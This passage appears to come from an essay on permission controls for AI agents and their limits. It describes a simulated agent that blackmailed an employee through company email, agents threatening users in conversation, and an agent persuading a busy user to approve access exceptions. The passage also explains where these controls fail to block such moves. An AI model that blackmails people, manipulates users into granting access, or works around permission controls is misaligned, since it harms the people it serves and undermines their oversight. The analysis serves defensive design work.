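Misuse of permissions that an agent needs for its job is harder to stop. Alex, the simulated agent that blackmailed Kyle Johnson, oversaw a company's email, which justified letting it both read and send messages. Alex might even have met the Rule of Two if the company had counted its internal mail as trusted. Iyer and Suresh Babu say their method can't prevent an agent from misusing a tool once it has been properly authorized.

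SEAgent's rule against sending email after reading highly sensitive personal data could have stopped Alex's message to Kyle. It would also have stopped many ordinary replies, so a company would probably have weakened it. A more practical version might let the agent reply to anyone who wrote to it but require approval to email anyone else. That version would still have let Alex threaten Kyle in a reply to one of Kyle's emails.

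A personal agent can threaten its user in their normal conversation, without access to email. Millstone and colleagues note that their system can't control what an agent writes in its final answer. The system can still make such a threat less believable. If an agent threatens to reveal a secret but has no way to send information out, a user who knows this has little reason to give in.

The obvious way for an agent to gain more access is then to persuade the user to approve an exception. An agent that knows its user well could present the request as urgent or routine and wait for a busy day to make it. Having separate software write the approval prompts would help, but the agent could still start persuading the user in conversation beforehand. The tests described here don't measure how well people resist such persuasion.

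Least privilege also can't make an agent do anything, so it offers no protection against the missed payments discussed earlier.
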